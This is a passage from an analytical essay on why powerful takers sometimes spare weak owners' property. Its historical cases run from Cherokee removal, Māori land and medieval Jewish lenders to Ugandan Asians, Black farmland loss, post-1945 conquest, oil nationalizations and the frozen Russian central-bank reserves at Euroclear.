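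Removal was not inevitable. The House passed the Indian Removal Act by 101 votes to 97, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, so two switched votes would have produced a tie. *Congress and the Political Economy of the Indian Removal Act* (Jenkins and Gray, 2023) found that members' general ideology predicted their votes better than party or region did. The Cherokee therefore came close to keeping their land for a while because of the convictions of members who had little to fear from removal themselves. A different vote might not have stopped Georgia, however.

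In Michigan, where settlers wanted the land less, about 6,000 Indigenous people still lived in 1850 on reservations or on land they had bought at public sales with savings from treaty payments. The buyers had acquired their land in the same way as their white neighbours, so an attack on their titles might have worried other owners. That could have helped to protect them, but it was never tested under pressure as strong as the Cherokee faced over Georgia's gold.

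### Australia, New Zealand and Tasmania

Britain took Australia without treaties but bought land in New Zealand, although it colonized them within about fifty years of each other. The legal historian Stuart Banner has examined why. Captain Cook and his companions reported in the 1770s that Australia had few people and no farming. British officials believed that farming created property in land, so when they founded a colony in 1788, they saw nobody they had to buy land from.

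Māori farmed, traded with Europeans and owned muskets. In 1840, when they vastly outnumbered the few thousand Europeans in New Zealand, the Treaty of Waitangi promised that they could keep their land for as long as they wished and gave the Crown the sole right to buy it. This fits the explanation that owners' own power protects their land, but Banner also gives weight to British ideas about property, which linked ownership to farming. Māori both farmed and could fight, so comparing them with other colonized peoples can't show which mattered more.

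By the 1830s many colonists in Australia realized that Aboriginal groups had their own territories and rules about land. Banner argues that it was then too late to change policy easily, because every settler's title came from the Crown and would be in doubt if the Crown had never owned the land. Here, because disturbing a general rule would have caused widespread harm, the rule protected the people who had taken the land rather than its first owners.

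Māori bargaining power did not last. Settlers outnumbered Māori by about 1860, and after wars broke out the government confiscated more than three million acres. A Native Land Court then turned shared holdings into titles that individuals could sell, and its fees and delays put many owners into debt. Banner calls the process "conquest by contract". By the early twentieth century Māori had lost most of their land, much of it through formally legal sales.

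Tasmania is Assadi's main example of near-total loss. He says its people had very simple technology and no government with which the British could negotiate, and that they are now "basically extinct". He also doubts that the conflict was really a war. But the governor declared martial law in 1828, and in 1830 he sent about 2,000 soldiers and civilians across the island to drive Aboriginal people out of the settled districts. Aboriginal people had killed more than 200 colonists by the time the fighting ended. Though they numbered a few thousand at most and had almost no firearms, they made the land hard to take. The colonists took it anyway because sheep pasture was so valuable.

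Negotiation was also possible. George Augustus Robinson, acting for the government, persuaded most of the surviving Aboriginal Tasmanians to leave for Flinders Island, where many died of disease. In 1846 some of those still alive petitioned Queen Victoria, saying that they had given up their country under an agreement with the governor and not as prisoners. The historian Henry Reynolds treats the petition as evidence of a broken treaty.

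Aboriginal Tasmanians also survived. Their communities today descend largely from Aboriginal women who lived with sealers on the Bass Strait islands, and from a few families on the main island. Assadi mentions the sealers' descendants, but says that genetic evidence contradicts many other people's claims to be Aboriginal. People in Tasmania do dispute who belongs, but an ancestry test can't settle who inherited a community's claim to land. The state returned several sites to Aboriginal ownership in 1995, so there was evidently a community to receive them.

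### How rare was total loss?

Assadi is right that conquerors often left people with something. Moctezuma's descendants became Spanish nobles, the rulers of Hyderabad kept their position under the British, and the Mongols taxed northern China instead of turning it into pasture. But in each case the owners were useful to the conqueror. A royal family that people already obeyed made a country easier to govern, and Chinese farmers paid taxes. These cases fit Olson's theory, but they are weak evidence that owners with nothing to offer are safe.

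The word "total" also makes the record sound better than it was. By Farrell and colleagues' count, Native nations in the contiguous United States lost more than nine-tenths of their documented land. That loss is still partial, but few people who live off their property could survive it. Assadi does not rule out partial losses, since he expects that future conflicts could leave humans with less than they were supposed to get.

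He also argues that the Tasmanians were unusually vulnerable because they and the British did not start out in the same property system. The Cherokee were much closer to sharing one with the settlers. They had treaties, farms, lawyers and a favourable Supreme Court judgment, but these delayed their removal by only a few years.

### Why courts changed their minds

Courts have since recognized some Indigenous claims, although the claimants could not have threatened a war. In *Late Homesteading*, Allen and Leonard (2021) argue that the government gave away so much western land between 1895 and 1930, long after it had defeated the tribes, because it expected to lose lawsuits over land it had taken in questionable ways. In their account, filling this land with settlers ensured that courts would order the government to pay for it rather than return it. They find that homesteads clustered on the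 land most open to legal challenge.

In the Lakota case, the U.S. Supreme Court held in 1980 that the government owed the Sioux compensation for taking the Black Hills in 1877. The Sioux have refused the award, which was more than $100 million with interest, because they want the land. In Calabresi and Melamed's terms, the Court applied a liability rule, which compensates owners for what is taken, a century late. The Sioux are still asking for a property rule, under which the land could not be taken without their consent.

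In *Mabo v Queensland (No 2)* (1992), the High Court of Australia held that the Meriam people of the Murray Islands had kept title to their land under their own customs. Indigenous people made up only about 2% of Australia's population, so their votes are unlikely to explain the ruling. The leading judgment rejected the old doctrine denying such title, partly because it rested on racial discrimination that Australian law no longer accepted. Australia had banned such discrimination in 1975, and an exception for Indigenous land had become harder to reconcile with the rest of the law. The judges also held that a valid grant of freehold had extinguished native title, which limited the ruling's effect on other landowners and let suburban homeowners keep their houses.

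In *McGirt v. Oklahoma* (2020), the U.S. Supreme Court held by five votes to four that Congress had never abolished the reservation it promised to the Creek Nation in the 1830s, so Oklahoma could not prosecute a Native man for crimes there. The reservation covers about three million acres and includes much of Tulsa. But the ruling concerned criminal jurisdiction, and no private owner lost land. Settlers, buyers and court-appointed guardians had acquired most of the reservation's land long before. The Court accepted that Congress could abolish the reservation if it said so clearly.

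These judgments are evidence that legal principle and changed attitudes can protect people with little force. Claimants had also gained some power through citizenship, organizations and experienced lawyers. They faced little resistance from other landowners because the courts had shielded those landowners' titles. When V is small, even modest values of O and C are enough.

In *Cowichan Tribes v. Canada* (2025), the Supreme Court of British Columbia declared that the Cowichan held Aboriginal title to about 800 acres in Richmond, near Vancouver, where their ancestors had a summer village. The judge found that some titles held by the city and the federal government were invalid, and suspended that part of the order for 18 months. She didn't cancel private titles, which the Cowichan hadn't asked her to do, but she held that the province must negotiate with the Cowichan over the privately owned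 land. Homeowners and businesses in the area began to worry about their property, and the province, the federal government and the city all appealed.

In December 2025 New Brunswick's Court of Appeal took the opposite approach, ruling that courts could not declare Aboriginal title over privately owned land. *Cowichan* is a harder test than *Mabo* because in *Cowichan* a general rule in favour of old titles can disadvantage present owners who did nothing wrong.

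## Wealthy minorities and the services they provided

Settlers could use Cherokee or Māori land without needing its owners. A merchant's or banker's business is harder to run without its owner, because much of its value lies in the owner's knowledge and contacts. If being useful can protect wealthy people who cannot defend themselves by force, it should have protected minority merchants and bankers.

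### Merchants who could leave together

Foreign merchants in medieval Europe often traded in towns where nobody would fight for them. In Boston, England, in about 1241, English traders beat the Flemish merchants there and stole their silver and money after a quarrel over one loan. Greif, Milgrom and Weingast argued in 1994 that merchant guilds made such towns safer by organizing boycotts. A later version of the argument, *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*, explains why a single merchant's threat to stay away was too weak.

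Suppose each merchant brings 100 of goods to a town every year, and the ruler charges him a toll of 5 and spends 2 of it on protecting him. Leaving one merchant unprotected saves the ruler 2. If the town already attracts as many merchants as it can use, others will take over the victim's trade, and the ruler loses almost nothing when the victim stays away. But if every merchant stays away, the ruler loses 3 a year on each of them, which is worth 27 today if he values next year's money at 90% of this year's. Leaving all of them unprotected would save him only 2 each, so a complete boycott is an effective threat.

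A boycott is hard to keep complete. As merchants leave, those who remain become more valuable to the ruler, who can offer them special terms and has good reason to honour them. When German towns boycotted Bruges in 1358, the city offered privileges to merchants from Cologne, who refused. The German towns had threatened to permanently exclude anyone who broke the boycott from their trading league, the Hansa. Von der Fehr and Harbord (2011), in *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade*, dispute that guilds needed to punish their own members, arguing that limiting who could join was enough.

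Bruges provides the best evidence that organization mattered. In 1280 most of the foreign merchants there moved their trade to Aardenburg because of repeated abuses, and they returned two years later under a new agreement. Bruges then kept its promises to the Italians and Spaniards, who were well organized, but ignored its agreement with the Germans, whose local office had no authority over merchants back home. In 1284 the German towns shut out Bremen for refusing to join a boycott of Norway, which showed that they could discipline one another. When the Germans boycotted Bruges on their own from 1307 to 1309, the city gave in and respected their rights.

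The Germans were no better armed in 1309 than in 1282, and they offered much the same trade, but by 1309 they could withdraw it together. Their own power protected their property, and that power depended on having somewhere else to go. In about 1050, when the ruler of Sicily doubled the tariff on Jewish traders, they sent their goods to Tunisia instead, and he backed down within a year.

Boycotts did not always work. The ruler of Tabriz, in Persia, seized the goods of Genoese merchants in 1340, and Genoa banned trade with the city. Four years later he promised compensation and good treatment, so the merchants went back. They were soon robbed again, and many died.

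### Lenders whom kings could replace

A king's lenders are in a weaker position than merchants because he already has their money. *Confiscation by the Ruler* (Barzel, 1992) examines why English kings let Jewish lenders keep any of their money. The Church forbade Christians to charge each other interest, so Jews could charge high rates and the king could tax the profits. If he seized the loans, he could collect what borrowers owed but could not go on charging them interest. By one estimate, Jews supplied about a seventh of royal revenue in the later twelfth century.

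Suppose Jewish lenders have lent out £1,000 and the king takes £200 a year from them in tax. At an interest rate of 10%, that income is worth £2,000 today, so he gains more by protecting the lenders than by seizing the £1,000. If rivals then force the lenders to charge less interest, and the king can collect only £50 a year, the income is worth £500 and he gains more by seizing the loans. A war that made him desperate for cash could also lead him to seize them.

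The king had also made lending almost the only service Jews could provide him. The law barred them from nearly every other business with Christians, and Jews who converted to Christianity lost their property and the right to charge interest. Barzel argues that these limits reassured borrowers that a lender would not use what they revealed to compete with them. The limits also left Jews with no other way to be useful to the king once he could borrow elsewhere.

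Veitch (1986), in *Repudiations and Confiscations by the Medieval State*, explains the timing of such seizures without assuming that either side was irrational. Kings tended to turn on one group of lenders when another could replace it. Italian companies had been lending to the English crown long before Edward I expelled the Jews in 1290. Philip IV of France arrested the Templars, a military order that had managed royal money, in 1307. In the 1340s Edward III stopped repaying the Italian companies and borrowed increasingly from English merchants.

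Barzel thinks Veitch overlooks a problem. A king who borrows only for himself will eventually owe more than he expects to borrow in future. He would then gain by defaulting, so lenders who foresee this won't lend to him at all. In Barzel's view, Jewish lenders could operate because most of their loans went to the king's subjects, which gave the king tax revenue that he would lose if they stopped lending.

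Both theories fit the English case, but so does the simpler explanation that Edward I could get more money by expelling the Jews than by keeping them. He and Henry III had taxed the Jewish community so heavily that little was left. Veitch cites a rough estimate of no more than £6,000 for all Jewish wealth in England in the 1270s. In 1290 Parliament granted Edward a tax that raised about £116,000, and many historians think he agreed to the expulsion partly to get it. If so, the Jews' usefulness to the king had protected them only from his own greed, not from opponents who could offer him more.

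### Who attacked during the Black Death

When plague reached Europe in 1347, rumours spread that Jews had caused it by poisoning wells. Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama (2017), in *Negative Shocks and Mass Persecutions*, studied 124 towns that had a Jewish community and a recorded death rate. Between 1347 and 1352, 58 of them killed or expelled Jews.

The towns hit hardest by the plague were the least likely to attack their Jews, the opposite of what we would expect if people had simply blamed Jews for the disease. A town whose death rate was 10 percentage points higher was about 9 percentage points less likely to persecute its Jews. Jedwab and colleagues argue that survivors in devastated towns needed Jewish services too much to destroy them. In support, they find that high death rates reduced persecution more where Jews lent money or served the trading sector, and less near the Rhine, where the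 rumor that Jews had poisoned wells spread.

Perhaps the worst-hit towns had too few healthy people to organize an attack. Jedwab and colleagues reply that a small group with axes and pitchforks was often enough, and that the pattern also holds among towns with middling death rates. The evidence on Jewish doctors is harder to reconcile with their explanation. These doctors should have been especially valuable during an epidemic, yet the death rate had no clearly stronger effect on persecution in towns where they worked. The link between deaths and persecution is therefore more convincing than the explanation Jedwab and colleagues give for it.

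Moneylending could also endanger the lender. In February 1349, before the plague arrived, a crowd in Strasbourg burned hundreds of Jews to death. The city cancelled the debts owed to them and shared out their cash. The chronicler Jakob von Königshofen thought that the Jews would have lived if they had been poor and the lords had not owed them money. Unlike a merchant, who is useful mostly for future trade, a lender has already provided much of his service in loans that borrowers have spent. In the taker's choice, each loan raises V, the value of robbing the lender, as well as P, what the taker would lose without the lender's services.

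### Ports where Muslims ran the shipping

Jha (2013), in *Trade, Institutions, and Ethnic Tolerance*, sets out three conditions under which a useful minority should be safe. First, the minority has to provide something that the majority doesn't, because otherwise the majority has a reason to drive it out as a competitor. Second, the service has to be hard to seize or copy. Machines are easy to seize, and others can learn most skills in time. Spain's rulers had depended on educated Jews as administrators, but by 1492 converts to Christianity could do the work, and the crown expelled the Jews who had not converted. Third, the majority needs a share of the gains, or it will be tempted to take the minority's profits.

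Muslim traders in India's medieval ports met all three conditions. Pilgrims travelling to Mecca created a huge market there that was closed to Hindus. Nobody could steal the traders' access to that market, and a rival network would have needed to be enormous to compete. Any Muslim could join the trade, which kept prices down for Hindu customers. A Muslim army had sacked the Hindu temple at Somnath in 1026, but in 1262 the temple's authorities granted temple land to a Muslim trader so that he would settle nearby.

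Europeans had broken Muslim control of this trade by the early eighteenth century. Even so, only about 10% of the 59 medieval ports had a Hindu-Muslim riot between 1850 and 1950, compared with about 40% of other towns. The gap was still about 25 percentage points after Jha allowed for differences in geography and history. From 1950 to 1995, the old ports had about half as many riots as similar towns.

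Jha used the medieval coastline to check whether traders had chosen towns that were already peaceful. Ships needed shelter from storms, so ports often grew up at inlets, whatever the local people were like. Towns that became ports because of their inlets were just as peaceful as other ports. So were ports that later silted up, which suggests that continuing sea trade was not the cause.

This case is a test that the own-power explanation should fail if it is wrong. The Muslims of these towns lost their special advantage, and two centuries later they were still safer than Muslims elsewhere. But they were also still useful to others. Surat's Bohras, a Muslim trading community, had moved into hardware and other trades that many Hindus avoided, and they paid for clinics that served everyone. In 2005, in districts whose main town was an old port, Muslims made up about 18% of the urban population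 but nearly 40% of the small traders.

In Ahmadabad, less than 140 miles from Surat, Muslim and Hindu weavers had competed for the same rich patrons. The city became notorious for religious riots, including 24 days of rioting in 2002 that killed more than 324 people. The comparison supports Jha's account, although riots are an imperfect measure of secure property, because officials can cheat a minority, or a government can expropriate it, without a riot.

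### Takers who did not bear the loss

"Aryanization" was the Nazi term for transferring Jewish property to non-Jews. Jews owned about 100,000 businesses in Germany in 1933. By the spring of 1938, boycotts, threats and official pressure had led owners to sell or close about 60,000 of them, and the government forced out most of the rest within a year. Buyers commonly paid far less than a business was worth, and the state then took much of what the seller received. Emigrants had to pay a tax of 25% of their wealth, and by 1939 they lost about 96% of any remaining money they converted into foreign currency. After the pogrom of November 1938, the government also fined German Jews a billion marks, roughly 6% of its annual revenue.

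*Discrimination, Managers, and Firm Performance* (Huber, Lindemann and Waldinger, 2021) measures part of what Germany lost by comparing large companies that had employed many senior Jewish managers before 1933 with those that had employed few. The firms that lost these managers had lower share prices, dividends and profits for years afterwards. Their combined loss in value was about 1.8% of Germany's annual national income. Managers with university degrees or close ties to other firms were the hardest to replace.

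The loss fell mainly on shareholders, many of whom had no say in the policy. Buyers got businesses cheaply, and the treasury got cash. Officials closed many small Jewish shops without looking for a buyer, which left other shopkeepers with fewer competitors.

The Nazis sometimes weighed usefulness. In 1933 the Jewish-owned department store chain Hermann Tietz was close to bankruptcy, and Hitler reluctantly allowed a rescue because about 14,000 jobs depended on it. The banks that provided the money then pushed the Tietz family out, since the business was useful to the government without them. Hatred also made the taker's reluctance, C, negative for committed Nazis, who would have paid to do the harm.

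Uganda's Asians ran much of the country's trade and industry. In August 1972 Idi Amin, the military ruler, gave them 90 days to leave, and at least 50,000 left with almost none of their money. The government handed out more than 5,600 businesses, farms and estates, mostly to individuals, including many soldiers and allies of the regime.

The new owners got buildings and stock, but not the suppliers' trust or the knowledge of how to run the business. Many sold what was on the shelves and could not replace it. Uganda produced about 152,000 tons of sugar in 1968, largely on two Asian-owned estates, and almost none by the early 1980s. Amin's killings and the war that removed him in 1979 also did much damage, so the expulsion can't explain the whole collapse. Later governments invited the owners back and returned thousands of properties.

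Providing a useful service protects owners only from people who would miss it. Seizing shops was a disaster for Uganda, but it made more sense for Amin. He had taken power in a coup and could lose it in another, so a shop he could give to an officer that month was worth more to him than years of future taxes. An officer who stripped a shop of its stock also gained, since he had never shared in its profits.

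Jha argues that South Asian traders in East Africa were vulnerable because closed family networks kept most of the gains from trade. He notes that Africans were more tolerant of one exception, the Ismailis, a Muslim community that paid for local public services. But Amin expelled the Ismailis along with the other South Asians. Sharing the gains may make a minority more welcome to its neighbours, but it gives little protection against a ruler who doesn't need their consent.

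### Black farmland and partition sales

Black landowners in the American South could be at a disadvantage because white planters wanted Black workers, and a family with its own farm didn't have to work for a planter. In Jha's terms, Black landowners were also competitors, since they sold the same crops as their white neighbours.

Black farmers owned about 16 million acres in 1910 and had lost more than 90% of it by 1997. *Black Land Loss* (Francis, Hamilton and colleagues, 2022) estimates the compounded value of the land lost between 1920 and 1997 at about $326 billion. Many white farmers also gave up farming in this period, and the total includes land that Black families sold willingly when they moved to cities, so only part of it is expropriation.

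In 2001 the Associated Press documented 107 cases in which Black owners lost land through violence, fraud or legal manipulation, more than 24,000 acres in all. Officials could also ruin a farmer without taking the land. County committees dominated by white farmers helped run federal loan programmes, and Black farmers who got loans late or not at all missed planting seasons and fell into debt. The government settled a lawsuit over this in 1999 and paid out about $1 billion.

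Other families lost land through ordinary property law. When owners die without a will, their heirs inherit the land jointly, and after a few generations a farm may have dozens of owners. Any of them can ask a court to divide it, and so can an outsider who buys one heir's share. If the court decides it can't divide the land fairly, it can order a sale of the whole farm, even if every other owner objects.

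Suppose ten cousins own a farm worth $200,000. A developer buys one cousin's share for $10,000 and asks a court to order a sale. The court holds a cash auction, the cousins can't raise the money, and the developer wins with a bid of $80,000. The other nine receive $8,000 each for shares worth $20,000. The developer has paid $82,000 for the farm, and nobody has broken the law. As with the Pung family's house, the price at a forced auction doesn't show how much the owners have lost.

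Partition law applies to every family, but in practice it seldom threatens wealthy ones, who write wills or put their land in a company. Many Black families in the South had good reason to distrust white lawyers and courts, and never made wills. Horwitz saw this danger in formal equality, since a general rule that looks as if it should protect weak owners can fail to do so.

More than twenty states have changed their partition law by adopting a model law completed in 2010. Its main drafter was Thomas Mitchell, one of Francis's co-authors. When a co-owner asks for a sale, the relatives can first buy out that share at an appraised price. If the land still has to be sold, the court normally puts it on the open market instead of auctioning it. Under these rules, the cousins would need $20,000 to keep their farm, which is still more than some families can raise.

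## Small states, foreign investors and frozen reserves

Families who lose farms through partition sales can ask a legislature to change the law, and courts will enforce the change. A country that loses land to a stronger neighbour can get much less help. The United Nations can condemn the seizure and the International Court of Justice can rule on some disputes, but neither has a police force. If owners keep property only through their own power, we would expect small states to keep disappearing.

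### Conquest since 1945

Half the countries on an 1816 map of the world no longer exist, according to the political scientist Tanisha Fazal in *State Death* (2007). Some were small German and Italian states that merged into larger ones. Fazal counts a state as dead when it formally loses control of its foreign policy to another state. Between 1816 and 1945, this happened by force about once every three years. At that rate, about 27 more states would have died this way by 2026.

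Altman's *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (2020) found only four attempts to conquer a whole country. North Korea failed to take South Korea in 1950, and North Vietnam took South Vietnam in 1975. Indonesia invaded Timor-Leste in 1975 and annexed it, but left in 1999. Iraq held Kuwait for seven months in 1990 and 1991. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 was a fifth attempt, and the war was still going on in late 2026. Fazal's essay *The Return of Conquest?* (2022) also counts some occupations as violent state deaths, including the American ones in Afghanistan and Iraq, although the United States wanted to replace those governments, not take their land.

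Fazal found only a weak relationship between a state's power and its survival, which counts against the explanation that states survive through their own power. Location mattered more. States between two rivals were especially likely to die, because each rival feared that the other would take the land first and neither could credibly promise to leave it alone.

Altman found, however, that attempts to conquer part of a country stayed far more common than earlier researchers had thought. Before 1945, a conqueror often started a war and then occupied a large area. More recently, states have tended to seize a small area first and then try to avoid a war. They increasingly choose places with few people and no garrison.

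Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948 and has kept its independence since, but in 2010 Nicaraguan troops occupied a few square kilometres of nearly empty wetland on its border. Costa Rica sued, and in 2015 the International Court of Justice ruled that the land was Costa Rican. Nicaragua later paid about $379,000 in compensation. Costa Rica got its land back even though the court has no police to enforce its rulings. However, the wetland was worth little to Nicaragua, and Costa Rica also has a defence treaty with the United States.

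Altman and Lee (2022) argue in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate* that neither resources nor ethnic ties explain most of these seizures, and that the cause is often officers who want to advance their careers. An officer who wins promotion by seizing an empty island gains even if his country loses. Idi Amin's soldiers benefited in a similar way when they received Asian-owned shops.

### Why most countries survive

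Fazal credits a norm against conquest. The United States promoted this norm after the First World War. By then, *The Return of Conquest?* points out, it had finished its own conquests, including those of Native American land. The norm looks like a rule that the winners adopted once they had little more to gain from conquest. Goettlich (2025), in *Territorial Integrity as an Etiquette of Thieves*, looks for its roots in nineteenth-century imperialism. Around 1900, for example, the great powers endorsed China's territorial integrity while controlling its ports and tariffs and demanding huge indemnities. China kept most of its territory partly because none of these powers wanted a rival to have it.

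Altman doubts that the norm had much effect. If it protected all territory, small seizures should have declined along with large ones. He concludes that states avoid actions likely to start a war, and that conquest declined because war did. A defender of the norm could reply that other governments will act to enforce it only when a whole country is at stake. That would also explain why small seizures did not decline along with large ones, but it would leave remote islands and border villages with little protection.

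Foreign powers have been selective even about rescuing whole countries. Kuwait had nearly a tenth of the world's oil and bordered Saudi Arabia, and an American-led coalition freed it within months. Timor-Leste had no such importance, and the United States went on arming Indonesia. But the United Nations never recognised Indonesia's annexation, so the Timorese still had a legal claim when Indonesia's government weakened in the late 1990s. The norm helped to preserve their title for 24 years, but tens of thousands of them died in that time.

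A lack of recognition also seems to leave a territory less protected. Nagorno-Karabakh, an Armenian-populated region inside Azerbaijan's recognised borders, governed itself for three decades, but no member of the United Nations recognised it as a state. Azerbaijan retook it in a day in September 2023, and more than 100,000 people fled. Foreign governments protested, but few thought their own borders were at risk. The region's patrons also failed to protect it. Armenia had lost a war in 2020, and Russia's peacekeepers did not intervene.

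Alliances probably explain part of the decline. Russia has invaded Georgia and Ukraine, which are outside NATO, but not Estonia, which has fewer than 1.4 million people and joined in 2004. This fits the idea that a patron's protection deters invasion. Nuclear weapons make a patron's threats more frightening, but they also protect states that seize territory. Russia's arsenal is one reason that no outside army has fought for Ukraine as one did for Kuwait. Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory in the 1990s, and in 1994 Russia promised to respect its borders. Ukraine's situation was close to the commitment problem of an owner in decline, although it had never had full control of the warheads.

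Conquest may also be less profitable than it used to be, because a modern economy depends on skills and trade that are hard to seize. The political scientist Peter Liberman disputed this in *Does Conquest Pay?* (1998). He argued that a ruthless occupier can extract a great deal from an industrial society, as Germany did from western Europe during the Second World War. Oil and farmland are even easier to exploit.

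The fall in whole-state conquest is too large to be chance. American alliances, nuclear weapons, the United Nations and a more open trading system all arrived within a few years of one another, and five attempts in eighty years are too few to show which mattered most. Small seizures are more common and so provide more evidence. They suggest that weak places are safest when taking them would risk a war with someone. Such seizures may become more common if Russia keeps the land it has taken. *Conquest Is Back* (2025) warns that other powers may be more tempted to wage wars of conquest, particularly if Russia wins international recognition of its gains.

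### The obsolescing bargain

Foreign companies can also become weak owners, though they rarely start out that way. A mining company has power before it builds a mine, because the government wants the investment and the company can go elsewhere. After building the mine, the company loses that power because it can't move the mine. The economist Raymond Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971).

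Suppose a mine costs 100 to build and will earn 30 a year, and the company could earn 10% on its money in another country. The company will build the mine only if it keeps at least 10 a year, so the government can take up to 20 a year. Once the mine exists, closing it and selling the equipment would raise only 20, which would earn 2 a year elsewhere. The company will therefore stay as long as it keeps slightly more than 2 a year, and the government can take almost 28.

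Even when the company's expertise no longer protects its profits from tax, it still protects the mine from outright seizure. If the government could earn only 21 a year by running the mine itself, it does better by collecting 28 a year in tax from the company. If local engineers learn to run the mine well enough to earn 29, the government does better by seizing it.

A company that foresees this won't build the mine, and the government will lose the 20 a year it could have had. Both sides would gain if the government could bind itself, for example by agreeing to arbitration abroad. Companies can also build in stages, so the government always has another investment to lose.

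The American company Kennecott found another solution in Chile, which was to arrange for a seizure of its mine to harm other people too. In the 1960s it sold Chile a majority share in the copper mine and lent the money back to the mine under a government guarantee. It also sold claims on future copper to customers and banks in Europe and Japan. Chile's Congress voted unanimously to nationalize the big copper mines in 1971, and the government then deducted so much for "excess profits" that it offered the main owners nothing. But it agreed to repay most of Kennecott's loan, because defaulting would have hurt lenders it still needed. Anaconda had no less force than Kennecott, but it had not built such a network and did worse.

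### Oil at high prices

Oil prices offer a better test than single cases because no oil company can choose when they rise. *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector* (Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin, 2011) examines nationalizations around the world from 1960 to 2006. Governments were more likely to nationalize when oil prices were high and when political institutions were weak. This pattern also held within individual countries over time, so permanent differences between countries such as Norway and Libya don't fully explain it.

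Their model explains why a government might seize an oil field even though it will run the field less well. Suppose the government takes half the profit in tax, could earn 70% as much by running the field itself, and would lose 5 a year in foreign loans and investment after a seizure. If the field earns 10 a year, the tax brings in 5, while seizure would bring in only 2 after those losses. If the oil price rises and the field earns 40, the tax brings in 20 and seizure 23. The government seizes the field once the field's annual profit passes 25. If weak courts and legislatures have already scared off most investors, a seizure might cost only 2 a year, and the threshold falls to 10.

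These numbers only illustrate how the results fit the taker's choice. A high price raises V and good institutions raise O, even if the companies' own power stays the same.

The main weakness of the evidence is that every country faces roughly the same oil price. High prices in the 1970s coincided with the end of empires and a new confidence among oil producers. Iraq nationalized its main foreign oil company in 1972, before prices quadrupled. Patrons had also become less willing to act. When Iran nationalized British oil in 1951, Britain organized a boycott, and two years later British and American agents helped overthrow the prime minister. Western governments did not respond like that in the 1970s. Each successful nationalization may also have encouraged the next.

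### Russia's money in Brussels

Since 2022, European governments have had a chance to take a much larger sum from an owner they regard as an aggressor. After Russia invaded Ukraine, they and their allies froze about €300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. Euronews' *Four EU countries renew push to use Russian assets to support Ukraine* (2026) puts the EU's share at €210 billion. Most of that share is at Euroclear, a company in Brussels that holds securities for banks and governments.

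Securities that a client keeps at Euroclear normally stay the client's property and never appear in Euroclear's accounts, its chief executive, Valérie Urbain, told the Belgian newspaper Le Soir in November 2026, in an interview translated by the Russian site InoSMI. But Russia's securities were mostly short-term, she said, and when they matured, Euroclear received cash that sanctions stopped it from handing over. It now owes the Russian central bank about €185 billion, more than 80% of its balance sheet. With other sanctioned owners included, the total was €204 billion at the end of September, according to Russia's state news agency, RIA Novosti (2026).

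Europe has left this debt in place but uses the income from the frozen money. Euroclear earned €3.6 billion on it in the first nine months of 2026, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026). Zoria (2026) explains in *Belgium points Ukraine to next year's European loan* that these earnings support an earlier loan to Ukraine. European governments argue that Russia has no right to the earnings because Euroclear owes no interest on the cash. But at 2% inflation, €185 billion returned without interest after ten years would be worth about €152 billion in today's money. In Barzel and Allen's terms, Russia still has a legal right to the money, but its economic right is much weaker.

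In 2025 the European Commission proposed going further by using the cash itself to fund Ukraine. Belgium objected, and at a summit on 18 December the EU chose to borrow €90 billion on the markets instead (The Brussels Times, *European Commission confirms frozen Russian assets still on the agenda*, 2026). Four member states reopened the question in August 2026. The Insider's *EU renews work on plan to use frozen €200 billion* (2026) reports that in September the Commission was again studying options, including moving the money to a separate entity.

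The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, said on the radio that he wanted to "take that money". His Belgian counterpart, Bart De Wever, replied that even such language could have legal consequences, and told his parliament in October that he was certain the Commission would not propose taking the money, according to The Brussels Times' *PM De Wever 'certain' European Commission will not reopen debate* (2026). In November the Commission's president proposed a further €45 billion loan, which Ukraine would repay only after Russia paid for war damage (EconoTimes, 2026). By early December the Dutch foreign ministry acknowledged that there had been no progress on using the assets, according to the Russian newspaper Izvestia.

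Fear of precedent is one reason for this restraint. Urbain said that investors she meets on her travels followed the 2025 debate and now ask whether Europe still upholds the rule of law. She warned that damage to Europe's reputation could drive money away. These investors are like the bystanders in Weingast's game, except that they can move their money without having to defend Russia. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that Saudi Arabia had privately hinted it might sell European bonds if Western governments seized the reserves, though the Saudi finance ministry denied making threats.

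But Urbain also has a more immediate reason to object. If the EU took the cash and left Euroclear with the debt, Euroclear would go bankrupt, and its shareholders include the Belgian state. Belgium fought hard to stop the plan and complained that other countries would not share the risk. Much of the potential loss would fall on Belgium, a small country, while Ukraine and its supporters would benefit. A different arrangement for sharing losses might have changed the outcome, even if everyone's view of precedent had stayed the same.

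Russia also has some power of its own. Its central bank sued Euroclear in Moscow for about €200 billion. In July 2026 the EU changed its rules so that European courts could stop claimants from enforcing Russian judgments outside the EU. According to Kommersant, the central bank suspects Euroclear of helping to arrange the change and has asked a Brussels court to seize the company's documents. The central bank is therefore using Belgian courts to defend money it could not recover by force.

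Other central banks' investments are a better guide to their fears than what they tell Euroclear, but the evidence is mixed. They bought more than 1,000 tonnes of gold a year from 2022 to 2024, about twice their average in the previous decade. Gold stored at home is hard for a foreign government to freeze, but they also had other reasons to buy it, including inflation. The euro's share of the world's currency reserves stayed close to 20%, so most of them evidently did not expect to be treated like Russia. Because they were reacting to a freeze, their behaviour can't show how many would move their reserves elsewhere after a confiscation.

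The size of Russia's deposit helps to protect it, because losing it would ruin the company that owes the money. A smaller owner has no such protection. When the Taliban took power in 2021, Afghanistan's central bank had about $7 billion in the United States. The American government froze the money, put half into a fund for the Afghan people, and left the courts to decide whether families of victims of the September 11 attacks could claim the rest. The courts refused, partly because a general rule protects a foreign central bank's property from such claims, but that rule did not give the Afghan central bank access to the money.

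## Enclosure and land grabs when land rises in value

Higher oil prices made governments more likely to nationalize foreign oil companies, even when the companies were no weaker than before. We can test whether the same happens to landowners who were weak to begin with. When the price of wheat or lithium rises, or prospectors find gold as they did in Cherokee country, a family's land can become worth taking while the family has the same votes, allies and weapons as before.

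The ruler spared an asset worth 100 because seizing it would have cost him 70 in fighting and 40 in lost work. If its value rises to 150, seizing it yields 150 − 70 = 80, compared with 40 from the work he keeps by holding back, so he no longer protects it. Seizing becomes the better choice once the value passes 110.

A jump in land value can ruin a farmer who has no legal right to refuse a sale, but it need not hurt one who has that right. If a farmer who can refuse values a field at 100 and a developer values it at 150, they can agree on a price in between and both gain.

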